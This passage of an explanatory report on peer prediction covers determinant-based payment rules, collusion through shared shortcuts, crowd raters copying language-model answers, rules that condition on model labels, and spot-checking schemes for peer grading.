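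### A rule that needs only a few tasks

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) removes this obstacle with a measure based on determinants. When the possible answers are "good" and "bad", the requester divides the tasks into two groups and makes a two-by-two table for each, counting how often the raters gave each pair of answers. A table's determinant is the number of "good, good" pairs times the number of "bad, bad" pairs, minus the product of the two mixed counts. Each rater's payment is the product of the two determinants.

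In Kong's example, two raters answer 11 yes-or-no questions and the determinants are −6 and −4. Each rater earns their product, 24, even though the raters tend to disagree. Consistent disagreement is as informative as consistent agreement, and the product rewards both.

The proof uses the fact that determinants multiply. For the plumbers, the determinant of the true probabilities is 0.6525 × 0.1525 − 0.0975² = 0.09. If Alice uses the strategy described by $a$ and $b$, the determinant for her reports is $(a-b)$ times as large. With more than two possible answers, her strategy is a larger table of probabilities. The absolute value of its determinant is also at most 1, and equals 1 only if she reports honestly or relabels the answers consistently. The two groups contain different tasks, so the average payment is proportional to the square of the determinant of Alice and Carol's joint report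 probabilities, and Alice maximises it by being honest whatever Carol does.

With $C$ possible answers, Kong's rule requires $2C$ tasks, or four for a yes-or-no question. The rule is exact with that many tasks, but its payments are very noisy. If Alice and Carol honestly report on the same four plumbers, each earns 1 about 4% of the time, −1 about 0.8% of the time and nothing otherwise. With a five-star scale and ten tasks, they earn nothing unless each uses all five ratings exactly once in each group of five tasks. More tasks would make payments less erratic, but a rater who never uses one of the possible answers always has an expected payment of zero, however informative the other answers are.

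The next table compares the rules, assuming that a rater's report on a task depends only on what he or she observed about it.

| Rule | Possible answers | What the requester must know | Tasks per rater | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Two | That honest raters agree more than by chance | 2 | No strategies pay more than honesty |
| Correlated agreement | Any number | Which answers go together | 2 | No strategies pay more than honesty |
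| Correlated agreement with estimated signs | Any number | Nothing | Many | Very likely that no strategies pay much more than honesty |
| Mutual information | Any number | Nothing | Unlimited | Honesty is best whatever the others do |
| Determinants | Any number | Nothing | Twice the number of answers | Honesty is best whatever the others do |

### What no multi-task rule can elicit

Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, ask when a requester can make honesty strictly better than any other strategy for a rater whose peers are honest. They give an exact answer for rules that score each report separately, which include every rule above except the determinant rule.

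In the plumber example, Alice should say "good" if she thinks the chance that Carol was satisfied is above a certain cut-off, and "bad" if it is below. The earlier prizes of 1.54 and 2.62 put the cut-off at 63%, which the site could choose only because it knew that Alice's belief would be either 39% or 87%. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule uses the overall share of "good" reports, 75% in this town, so the cut-off moves if the plumbers get better or worse. Alice's belief is always above that share after a good job and below it after a bad one.

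When there are more possible answers, a rule divides the possible beliefs into regions with flat boundaries, and every belief that goes with an answer must lie in that answer's region. The boundaries can shift with other raters' overall reporting habits, but only in ways that the site can reproduce by comparing reports across tasks.

If raters use the same strategy on all tasks, multi-task rules, including Kong's, also cannot guarantee that honesty is strictly better than swapping answers unless the requester knows something about how raters' tastes are related. Suppose Alice and Carol each rate films as "high" or "low", and Carol says "high" 80% of the time when Alice gives one answer and 20% of the time when Alice gives the other. A requester who knows that they have similar tastes can tell which of Alice's answers means "high". If the requester thinks they might have opposite tastes, no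 payment rule can guarantee that Alice does strictly better by being honest than by swapping her answers, even if Carol is honest. Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid the problem by assuming that honest raters tend to agree.

Getting raters to report probabilities truthfully is harder still. Zheng and colleagues consider two raters whose signals are independent once the truth is fixed, and a requester who is unsure how accurate they are. If the quantity of interest has three or more possible values, a rule that scores each report separately can't elicit just a rater's average estimate. The requester has to ask for something equivalent to the rater's full probability distribution.

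### Why a full coalition can still win

These guarantees are consistent with the result that no payment rule can stop a full coalition that shares its pay, because the guarantees assume that Alice's report on Bob depends only on what she saw of Bob's work. Zheng and colleagues note that the multi-task literature always assumes this. Dasgupta and Ghosh rely on raters not knowing who their peers are, and Kong assumes that raters don't communicate.

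If Carol copies Alice's honest reports, the two always agree about the same plumber, and under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule their score rises from 0.18 to 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. If they decide in advance to call half of the plumbers good and the other half bad, their score is about 0.5, and the site gets no information about the plumbers.

A requester can block the simplest plans of this kind by showing each rater the tasks in a different random order. Shnayder and colleagues prove that raters then can't gain by varying their strategy with a task's position. If Alice and Carol agree to say "good" for the first ten plumbers and "bad" for the next ten, they won't have the same first ten. Shuffling doesn't help if they base their answers on something both can see in the task itself, such as the first letter of the plumber's name.

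### Bonuses and cut-offs

All of this assumes that raters want the highest possible average score. In practice, a firm may pay a bonus for scores above some level or drop raters who fall below it, and students may care only about their letter grade.

Suppose Alice and Carol report on the same two plumbers, and the site uses each report once for agreement and once for the deduction. If both are honest, Alice's average score per plumber is 1 in 19.9% of cases, −1 in 1.9% and 0 in the rest. If Alice always says "good", she always scores 0. A firm that fires anyone with a negative score would therefore give her a reason to always say "good", even though honest reporting scores higher on average.

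Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stronger requirement, stochastically dominant truthfulness. If the peer is honest, an honest rater must be at least as likely as a lying one to reach any given cut-off score. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score, however the bonus depends on the score. They find that none of the existing rules they examine meets this requirement without strong assumptions about the raters' signals.

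One remedy is to turn the score into the chance of winning a fixed prize. If a score of −1 gives no chance and a score of 1 makes winning certain, Alice wins 59% of the time by being honest and 50% of the time by always saying "good". Because there are only two outcomes, anyone who wants the prize will prefer the highest chance of winning it.

But the lottery adds a lot of luck to the scores. Zhang and colleagues measure a rule's sensitivity by how much the average score rises with effort, relative to the random variation in scores. For plain agreement on 100 questions, a single lottery makes the rule ten times less sensitive. Running a separate lottery for each small group of questions and averaging the results recovers part of the loss.

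Zhang and colleagues propose a rule without a lottery, called enforced agreement, for tasks with two possible answers. The requester sets a quota, such as 75 "good" reports out of 100. If Alice says "good" 80 times, the requester changes five of those reports, chosen at random, to "bad" and pays her for each match with Carol. This stops her from gaining by giving the more common answer too often. The rule meets the stronger requirement if honest raters agree more often than they would by chance.

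Zhang and colleagues prove this only for a rater with an honest peer, but in the plumber example the quota also protects against the simplest collusion. If Alice and Carol both say "good" every time, the requester changes 25 of Alice's reports, so she matches Carol on 75 tasks, compared with about 79 under honest reporting.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulations of 50 raters, combining enforced agreement with a bonus for high scores elicited effort more cheaply than payments proportional to the score. The saving was larger when the requester wanted more effort. Enforced agreement no longer meets the requirement when there are more than two possible answers.

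Raters who want fair pay also care how much their payment depends on luck. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) used simulations and real peer-grading data to test how well peer-prediction payments track the quality of each person's reports (*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*). Students typically grade only three to six pieces of work per assignment, so there are few reports to average over. Most of the payment rules did poorly compared with simple baselines, and those that measured quality best were highly vulnerable to strategic reporting. Adding a statistical model of how graders make errors improved some rules on both counts, but the model has to fit the graders reasonably well.

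## Collusion through a shared shortcut, including language models

Multi-task rules pay raters for agreeing on the same item more often than they would on two different items. Honest work produces that pattern, but so does reporting any feature of the items that all the raters can see. Some of these features, such as the length of an answer or the label a language model gives it, take almost no effort to observe. Raters who report such a feature can outscore honest raters without telling the requester what they think.

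Shnayder and colleagues rule this out by assuming that items differ only in the signals raters get from them, but they acknowledge that raters may earn more by coordinating on an unintended signal than by reporting honestly. They credit the point to Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), who modelled a signal that takes no effort to observe, looks the same to every rater and is unrelated to quality, in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*.

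### Even and odd invoices

Suppose every plumbing job has an invoice number, and Alice and Carol say "good" when it is even and "bad" when it is odd. They always agree about the same job and agree about two different jobs half the time. By this report's own calculation, they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, against 0.18 for honest work. Shuffling the jobs doesn't prevent this, because each invoice number stays with its job.

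A rater who uses the shortcut scores zero on average against an honest peer, because the two agree half the time whether they report on the same job or on different ones. If the site matches raters at random in a large pool, a colluder's average score is 0.5 times the share of peers who also use the shortcut. This exceeds 0.18 once that share passes 36%, which takes 37 colluders in a pool of 100.

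A single rater may join sooner, because colluders also lower the scores of honest raters. Once about 26% of the others use the shortcut, it pays better than staying honest. If inspecting the work also costs a client 0.10 per job, honesty is worth only 0.08, and a group can profit from the shortcut once it makes up 16% of the pool.

The shortcut doesn't have to split the jobs evenly. If everyone reports a feature that is present in a share $p$ of the jobs, they score $2p(1-p)$, which is more than 0.18 for any $p$ between 10% and 90%. If colluders picked a feature present in 75% of the jobs, they would say "good" exactly as often as honest clients do and would score 0.375.

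Kong's determinant rule is easier to exploit. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) considers two raters who see four tasks in the same order and both report "high, low, high, low" whatever they observe. They always earn 1, while honest raters earn 1/4 on average, even though in this example they always see the same thing. With the plumber figures, honest raters would earn about 0.03, so a rater would earn more by using the fixed pattern once just over 3% of peers used it. The pattern also breaks the guarantee that honesty is best whatever the others do, because an honest rater paired with someone who reports the pattern earns 0 on average but would earn 1 by copying it.

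### Reports that depend on several items

Raters can also vary their reports from task to task without any plan to collude. For example, a student who has just failed three classmates may hesitate to fail a fourth. Frongillo proves that under the determinant rule, honesty is still a best response for a rater who can use any such strategy, as long as the other raters treat every task alike.

Correlated agreement doesn't have this property in general. In *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies*, Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023) found cases with three possible answers in which a rater whose peers are all honest gains by letting what she saw in one item affect her report on another. This happens when the requester scores her using a peer's report on a second item that she has also seen. The requester can prevent it by choosing a second item that the peer answered and she did not.

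Zhang and Schoenebeck also propose matching agreement, which uses Alice's report on a shared item and Bob's reports on that item and one other. It rewards Alice if her report fits Bob's report on the shared item better than it fits his other report, given how honest reports are related. Raters cannot earn more with any pair of strategies than by both being honest, even if they look at all their items before answering. The rule needs roughly as many tasks as correlated agreement.

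But it wouldn't stop Alice and Carol from using invoice numbers, and Zhang and Schoenebeck state in a footnote that their model excludes cheap signals. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) is newer and has a still narrower scope. It works out how many tasks a rule needs, but only for raters who apply the same strategy independently to each task.

### Raters who ask the same model

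Somebody has to suggest the invoice rule, and the others have to hear about it. With a language model, reporters don't need to communicate. If two strangers each paste an item into the same chatbot and submit its answer, their reports will be correlated even though neither knows the other exists.

Suppose raters must say which of two answers is better, and each is better half the time. A careful rater picks the better one 85% of the time and the model picks it 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two honest raters agree on 74.5% of shared items and on half of different items, so their score is the difference, 0.245. Two raters who copy the model score 0.5. A copier scores 0.14 against an honest peer, because the model is often right. Once about 23% of the other raters copy the model, copying gives a higher average score than honest rating.

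With a better model, a rater who copies it can outscore honest raters even if nobody else copies. If the model were right 90% of the time, a copier would score 0.28 against honest peers, more than another honest rater would. Fairly old models may already be good enough for this. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied people's preferences between pairs of AI-written answers in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. They found that GPT-4's labels shared more information with a human rater's labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. Under correlated agreement, a rater who copied GPT-4 could therefore expect to score higher than an expert.

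### How many paid raters use language models

Estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched timestamps in the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly to those people's records on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026.

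About 68% of these people had used ChatGPT to help with a submission at least once, but only 1% of all submissions involved its help. That share didn't rise detectably over the three years. Just 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true share of AI-assisted submissions could be higher, because ChatGPT was the only service observed and 76.5% of the participants also used another AI service more than once a month. However, the sample excluded people who rarely or never use ChatGPT.

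About half of the assisted submissions included fixed-format answers, such as choices or ratings, which Prolific's optional detector doesn't check. More than half involved help with something subjective or personal, such as a preference or an evaluation. Assistance was more likely on longer and better-paid tasks. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and instructions visibly prohibiting AI.

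In June 2026, 6% of the German Prolific users surveyed in *Hybrid Panels* (2026) said they used AI to generate answers or pick multiple-choice options, and 73% said they didn't use it at all. In another survey of around 800 Prolific users, described in a Stanford GSB article, nearly a third reported having used language models for some of their survey work. That question covered any past use, so the share of submissions involving language models could still be low.

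How often crowd workers use language models depends heavily on the task and the platform. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that workers used one for around 30% of answers on a text summarisation task. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a series of surveys with 250 participants and found rates from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Some of this use may involve no person. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study in which chatbots appeared to have completed 16% of the Mechanical Turk responses.

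So on Prolific, a rater who copies a model will usually be compared with someone who doesn't. On Mechanical Turk, the share of copiers may well be higher than the 23% in the example. But most of these measurements come from surveys and writing tasks, so I hesitate to apply them to people who compare AI answers all day.

Some requesters notice the correlation. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four had seen signs of language models in their data, and 14 of those cited high similarity between different workers' answers. Language-model use is harder to spot when the answer is a single click, because there is no writing style to examine. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that patterns across a respondent's full set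 of answers can also reveal it.

### Paying only for agreement beyond the model

Zhang, Pang and colleagues adapt correlated agreement to this problem. Their rule uses the model's labels to work out how much agreement the model could explain, and rewards only the rest. It works as follows:

1. The requester asks a language model to label the items, or a sample of them.
2. The requester groups the items by the model's label.
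3. Within each group, the requester finds which pairs of reports occur together on the same item more often than chance would predict. These pairs count as agreement. With two possible answers, this usually just means that the reports match.
4. For each of Alice's items, the requester picks a random peer who also labelled it. Alice gains 1 if their reports agree.
5. The requester then picks another of the peer's items from the same group. Alice loses 1 if her report on the first item agrees with the peer's report on this one.
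6. Alice's score is the average within each group, weighted by how common each of the model's labels is.

Step 5 catches the copiers. Suppose Alice and Carol both copy the model. On every item where the model prefers the first answer, both say "first", so they agree as often on different items as on the same item, and they score 0. Honest raters disagree with the model in ways that depend on the item. In the example with the 70% model, they say "first" on 64% of those items. They therefore agree 54% of the time on different items and 74.5% of the time on the same item, and score about 0.21.

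The requester's copy of the labels won't match the raters' copies exactly, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If each run gives the model's usual answer 95% of the time, two copiers score about 0.08 instead of 0, which is still well below the honest score.

### Which assumptions held

The strength of the guarantee depends on how raters cheat. Zhang, Pang and colleagues call a strategy naive if a rater reports honestly on some items and guesses or copies the model on the rest. Honesty beats every naive strategy if, within the groups, two human judgements share more information than two model labels do, and more than a human judgement and a model label do.

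A rater can combine her own judgement with the model's. For example, she might do the work and then report "no" only if both her answer and the model's are "no". This can raise her payment if her own "no" and the model's "yes" are both very reliable. Ruling out all such strategies takes much stronger assumptions. Given the requester's own copy of the model's labels, a rater's copy must reveal almost nothing more about the true answer. If the true answer is also known, the rater's copy must reveal almost nothing about other raters' copies.

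Small errors in these conditions can greatly weaken the guarantee. With two possible answers and an error of 0.01 in each condition, the theorem allows a dishonest strategy to beat honesty by up to 0.28. For comparison, two human raters in the experiments shared between 0.15 and 0.29 of information after conditioning.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the assumptions on two existing datasets. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, Prolific workers had compared pairs of AI answers to 10,461 prompts on a five-point scale, with two ordinary raters and two experts per comparison. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Phi and Mistral each labelled every item three times.

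The assumptions for arbitrary cheating generally failed. Two runs of the same model usually still shared information after conditioning on a third run. The weaker assumption for naive cheating held in almost every case, provided that the requester used the same model as the cheaters.

The one exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where two GPT-4 runs shared 0.256 and two human raters shared 0.225. If every rater copied GPT-4, they would all earn more than by being honest. The other four models came close, with 82–87% of the human figure on this dataset. If every rater copied the same one of these models, they would lose less than a fifth of their pay, and for many raters the time saved would be worth more than that.

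### Catching simulated cheaters

A requester can also use the scores to decide whose work to discard. To test this, Zhang, Pang and colleagues treated the original raters as honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of the raters copied a model, up to another 20% guessed at random, and up to 20% more gave the most common answer nine times out of ten.

The table shows the results when the copiers and the requester both used GPT-4. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen original rater outscores a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figure in brackets is the method's 10th percentile across the trials. The error model is a standard statistical method that estimates the true answers and each rater's error rates together.

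| Judgement | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Error model | Agreement that differs from GPT-4 | Conditioned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.75 (0.64) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.92 (0.85) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferred AI answer | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.70 (0.45) | 0.85 (0.77) |

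The conditioned rule helped most with preferences, where in bad cases the other methods ranked cheaters above honest raters. It did well even though GPT-4 had violated the assumption for naive cheating, probably because copiers made up at most a fifth of the crowd and the requester mostly compared them with people. The result supports using the rule to find a minority of copiers, but it doesn't show that the rule would deter a majority from copying.

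The conditioned rule wasn't always the best. When the copiers used Phi on the preference data, it scored 0.93 and the error model scored 0.97. The error model also tends to do better when all the cheaters guess or favour the common answer, or when there are few copiers, because they then stand out from the other reporters.

Labelling half the items with the model was enough to beat correlated agreement in nearly every case, and labelling a fifth was sometimes enough. Some of the original raters may have been cheating too, which is an unavoidable weakness of the test.

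Zhang, Pang and colleagues also tried a version for written work, using reviews of 500 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 scores for aspects such as novelty and clarity. Before comparing a review with other reviews, the requester removed whatever it had in common with a model-written one. This detected cheaters better than comparing the reviews directly, but the theoretical guarantees don't apply to this version.

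### When the requester doesn't know the shortcut

These results depend on the requester having labels from the model that the raters copy. In the example, suppose the raters copy a second model that is also right 70% of the time but makes different mistakes. If the requester conditions on the first model, two copiers score 0.49 and two honest raters score 0.21. A copier also scores 0.12 against an honest peer, so copying scores higher than honesty once about 19% of the others use the second model. Ordinary scoring would have been slightly better for the requester, since its threshold was 23%.

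Real models share some mistakes, so conditioning on a different model from the one the copiers used may remove some of their advantage. In the experiments, though, when the requester did this, a copier's labels often still shared much more information with human labels than random answers did.

If the requester suspects several models, it can calculate a rater's score conditional on each model's labels in turn and keep the lowest. An honest rater should score reasonably well every time, while a copier should score badly when the requester conditions on the model they used. This worked well in simulations where each copier used one of two models and the requester had labels from both. A longer list of suspected models makes an honest rater more likely to get a low score by chance. If every cheater uses a different model, the problem is smaller, because their answers agree less and older methods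 can detect them.

The same approach works for any shortcut that the requester can measure. A firm that suspects its raters of favouring longer answers can group the comparisons by which answer is longer. Grouping by many features at once soon leaves too few items in each group. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 groups, and a typical rater in the preference dataset labelled only about 180 items. The approach also doesn't stop colluders who agree on something obscure. Alice and Carol would still score 0.5 with their invoice numbers if the site conditioned on a language model's labels.

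More accurate models create a different problem, because they leave honest raters little to add. If the model in the example were right 95% of the time, honest raters would score only 0.05 under the conditioned rule, and the requester would have to pay about four times as much as with the 70% model to give them the same reason to work. Zhang, Pang and colleagues also warn that if models become much better than people at a task, the agreement that remains after conditioning may consist of mistakes that people share, and the rule would then reward those mistakes.

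## Spot checks and other trusted answers

A requester can check whether raters' reports are right even if it can't guess which shortcut the raters share. It can ask someone it trusts to judge a few of the same items, compare the reports with those judgements, and pay raters for matching them. This comparison is called a spot check. In a large course, for example, a teaching assistant might regrade some of the essays that students have graded.

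If the site sees only reports, no payment rule can stop a full coalition that shares its pay, but trusted answers weaken even that coalition. If an inspector checks some of Bob's jobs, the reports that pay the most on those jobs depend on the quality of the work, and clients can't change that by agreeing among themselves.

### How much checking makes effort worthwhile

Suppose the requester checks a share $p$ of the items, and raters can't tell which. A rater earns a bonus $B$ for each checked item on which her report matches the trusted answer. If she works carefully, she matches with probability $q_H$, at a cost of $c$ per item. If she takes a shortcut, she matches with probability $q_L$, at no cost. Careful work pays if

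$$pB\,(q_H-q_L)\ge c.$$

In the earlier example, a careful rater picks the better of two AI answers 85% of the time, and a language model does so 70% of the time. Suppose careful reading costs 0.10 per item, the trusted answer is always right, and the requester checks 5% of the items. The bonus must then be at least 0.10/(0.05 × 0.15) = 13.33 to stop raters from copying the model. If their only shortcut were guessing, 5.71 would be enough. If the trusted person is right only 90% of the time, a careful rater matches on 78% of checked items and a copier on 66%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 12, so the bonus must rise to 16.67.

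Checking fewer items doesn't cost the requester more on average. With a perfect trusted answer, $pB$ must be at least 0.667 however many items the requester checks, so a careful rater still earns about 0.57 per item. But her pay varies more when the requester checks fewer items. If she rates 100 items and the requester checks 5% of them, she has about a 1% chance of earning no bonus. If the requester checks 1% and pays 66.67 for each match, that chance is 43%.

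The bonus must also be larger when the shortcut is more accurate. If the model is right 80% of the time, the bonus must be 40 when the requester checks 5% of items. If the model is as accurate as a careful rater, no bonus is large enough to make raters read carefully. The requester would then have little reason to pay for careful reading, unless it wanted people's own opinions.

A rater's bonus doesn't depend on anyone else's report, so careful and honest work is her best choice whatever the others do, as long as raters don't share what they find. If they do share, Carol can copy Alice's careful answers and be right 85% of the time without reading anything, and the requester pays for two opinions but gets one. If three raters all read carefully and then submit their majority view, each is right 94% of the time and earns more, but the requester never sees where they disagreed. Raters who share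 information can also recognise reused test questions, so the requester must use new ones.

### Whether peer payments reduce the need for checks

A requester who can check only a few items might want to use peer prediction for the rest. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare this hybrid with a simpler rule that gives a fixed reward for every unchecked item. They had already used the simpler rule in a large class for three years, and report that it worked well.

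They first prove that peer prediction alone can't guarantee that honest reporting earns the most. Under a rule based only on reports, pay depends on the statistical pattern in the reports, not on what they are about. Suppose the rule pays at least as much for pattern A as for pattern B, and that in some course essay length follows pattern A while essay quality follows pattern B. Students in that course would earn at least as much by reporting length, and they wouldn't have to read the essays. The proof covers every rule that doesn't require knowledge of how the signals are distributed.

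The same shortcut undermines the hybrid. Suppose the requester uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to score each rater against both trusted answers and peers' reports. Each point is worth 1, and careful work still costs 0.10 per item. A careful rater scores 0.35 on average against the trusted answers and, as before, 0.245 against another careful rater. Two raters who report the same irrelevant feature score 0 against the trusted answers but still 0.5 against each other.

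With fixed pay for unchecked items, careful work is worthwhile if $0.35p \ge 0.10$, so the requester must check 29% of the items. Under the hybrid, everyone earns at least as much from careful work as from the shared shortcut if

$$0.35p+0.245(1-p)-0.10\;\ge\;0.5(1-p),$$

which requires checking 59%. To make the shortcut unstable, so that a single rater would abandon it while everyone else kept using it, the requester must check 71%. The next table gives these shares, along with those for raters who can all copy the same language model.

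| What raters can agree on | Fixed pay for unchecked items | Peer payments, with honesty best-paid | Peer payments, with the shortcut unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature unrelated to quality | 29% | 59% | 71% |
| A model that is right 70% of the time | 67% | 88% | 90% |

Raising the pay reduces the checking needed under the simpler fixed-pay rule much more than under the hybrid. If each point were worth ten times as much, the requester would need to check only 3% of items under fixed pay but still 44% under the hybrid, because the hybrid's reward for the shared shortcut would grow too.

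Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that the hybrid needs at least as many checks whenever the shortcut would be an equilibrium that pays more than honesty if there were no checks and honest reporting took no effort. Under their assumptions, this condition held for every applicable peer prediction rule they knew of. These rules came from twelve papers and included correlated agreement.

### What the comparison assumes

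For this result, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown assume that the requester wants to minimise checks and doesn't care how large the rewards are, which suits grades or reputation points better than money. They also assume that raters either make a fixed effort or none, use the same strategy for every item, and can all see the same shortcut without effort.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that even hundreds of students taking a shortcut could each combine several superficial features, such as an essay's length and spelling, and arrive at similar grades without agreeing on any one feature. This later version of the work also allows the shortcut to be somewhat related to quality.

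The most important assumption is that honesty must be the best-paid equilibrium. If honesty only has to be an equilibrium, the hybrid needs no checks in the example, because a careful rater with careful peers already earns 0.245 for work that costs 0.10. Whether peer payments help therefore depends largely on whether raters would find and use the shortcut together.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, write that their results "refute, or at least qualify" the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. They measure the cost in money, let raters choose how hard to work, and don't allow negative payments. The ban on negative payments matters because, with large enough fines for bad work, a few checks would be enough. In their model, the requester ranks raters by score and gives larger prizes to higher ranks. The cheapest scores are then those that respond most to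 effort relative to their random variation, and a score based on a few checks varies a lot by chance.

Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs of AI answers and is right 85% of the time. Her number of matches with an equally accurate peer across all 100 pairs is as sensitive to her accuracy as a check of 33 pairs. Xu and colleagues would call this a spot check equivalence of 0.33, on a scale where 1 is as good as checking everything and 0 is as good as paying at random. If the peer is right only 60% of the time, comparing all 100 pairs is only as sensitive as checking about two. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier simulations in which peer prediction did about as well as checking 20% of the tasks, provided that raters worked reasonably hard.

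But Xu and colleagues assume that raters truthfully report what they observe and all work equally hard. Their reply therefore applies to raters who act alone and does not answer the argument about shared shortcuts.

Trusted answers can also reach raters indirectly. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a design by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. Teachers check only the top layer, and students in each lower layer earn their marks by agreeing with the layer above. Students in the top layer do best by being honest, which makes honesty best for the layer below them, and so on down. Students in any layer gain nothing by taking a shortcut, because the students above aren't using it. The drawback is that all students must know which layer they are in.

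### Checking some reports more often than others

The calculations so far assume that the site checks every report at the same rate, which is wasteful when most items are alike. Suppose an inspector judges Bob's work as accurately as a client does. An honest client matches the inspector 80.5% of the time, and a client who always says "good" matches 75% of the time. If looking at the pipes costs 0.25 and a match pays 5, the site must check 91% of jobs to make looking worthwhile.

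Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, let the chance of a check depend on the report. A client earns 5 if the site checks her report and it matches, and nothing otherwise. Let $x_G$ and $x_B$ be the chances that the site checks a "good" and a "bad" report. Looking must pay better than always saying "good" and better than always saying "bad", which gives two conditions:

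$$0.1525\,x_B-0.0975\,x_G\ge 0.05,\qquad 0.6525\,x_G-0.0975\,x_B\ge 0.05.$$

The numbers on the left are the chances that a client and the inspector both see bad work (0.1525), both see good work (0.6525), or disagree in one direction (0.0975). The 0.05 is the cost of looking divided by the prize. The lowest checking rates that satisfy both conditions are 13.9% for "good" reports and 41.7% for "bad" ones. On average, the site checks about 21% of reports instead of 91%.

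Each check is a chance to earn the prize, so checking "bad" reports three times as often makes the expected reward for being right about bad work three times as large. A site could get the same effect by paying a larger prize for "bad", as Jurca and Faltings did with prizes of 1.54 and 2.62. Zarkoob and colleagues keep the prize fixed because a course often allots a fixed share of the grade to peer review.

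Their rule sometimes leaves a trusted answer unused. Suppose Alice says "good" and Carol says "bad" about the same job, and the site sends the inspector because of Carol's report. The site could check Alice's report too at no extra cost. But if it always did this, "good" reports would earn the prize more often, and the site would have to check more "bad" reports to compensate. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that using every available trusted answer can increase the total amount of checking. Their results cover only two possible grades and require the site to know how common each signal is.

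### Finding a reliable minority

Spot checks are meant to change what raters do. A requester can also use trusted answers to find the good reports, while accepting that many raters will lie.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that this is possible even if most raters are dishonest. Suppose a requester has a large collection of drawings and wants to find the best tenth. Each rater judges a random selection. A fifth of the raters are reliable, but the requester doesn't know which ones. The others know exactly how the reliable raters behave and can collude in any way.

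In this case, the requester has to judge some drawings itself, because it can't identify the reliable raters from the reports alone. Another fifth of the raters could copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly, but with the drawings shuffled, so that they praise drawing 12 whenever the reliable raters would praise drawing 85, and both groups would look equally consistent.

The requester doesn't have to judge many items. The reliable raters roughly agree on the ranking, so they form a cluster that contains at least a fifth of the crowd. At most five separate clusters can be that large, and the requester only needs to find out which one agrees with its own taste.

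Finding the clusters is the hard part, because two raters in a large crowd will probably have rated no drawings in common. The algorithm therefore estimates which drawings each rater would have put in the top tenth. It looks for a complete table of these lists that fits the submitted ratings but contains few distinct patterns, which mathematically means a table of low rank. To keep the rank low, the algorithm limits the table's nuclear norm, which is easier to optimise than the rank itself. Every list has the same length, so a spammer who gives top marks to half of the drawings gets no more influence than a rater who praises only a tenth.

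The requester then judges some randomly chosen drawings and compares its ratings with each rater's list. The algorithm averages the best-performing fifth of the lists and draws the final selection from that average. The requester should make its judgements only after everyone else has finished, so that colluders can't tailor their reports to those judgements.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of reliable raters, $\beta$ the share of items the requester wants to keep, and $\epsilon$ the acceptable loss in average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal numbers of raters and items, the algorithm succeeds with 99% probability if the numbers of ratings are at least a constant times

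$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}\ \text{ per rater},\qquad \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\epsilon^2}\ \text{ for the requester}.$$

Neither number depends on the size of the crowd, just as the sample needed for an opinion poll depends on the desired precision and not on the population. Estimating the average quality of one list to within $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ ratings of drawings on that list. Only a share $\beta$ of randomly chosen drawings will be on it, which is why $\beta$ appears in the formula. The logarithm is there because the requester compares several lists at once. A larger crowd adds raters to each cluster but doesn't allow more clusters of the required size.

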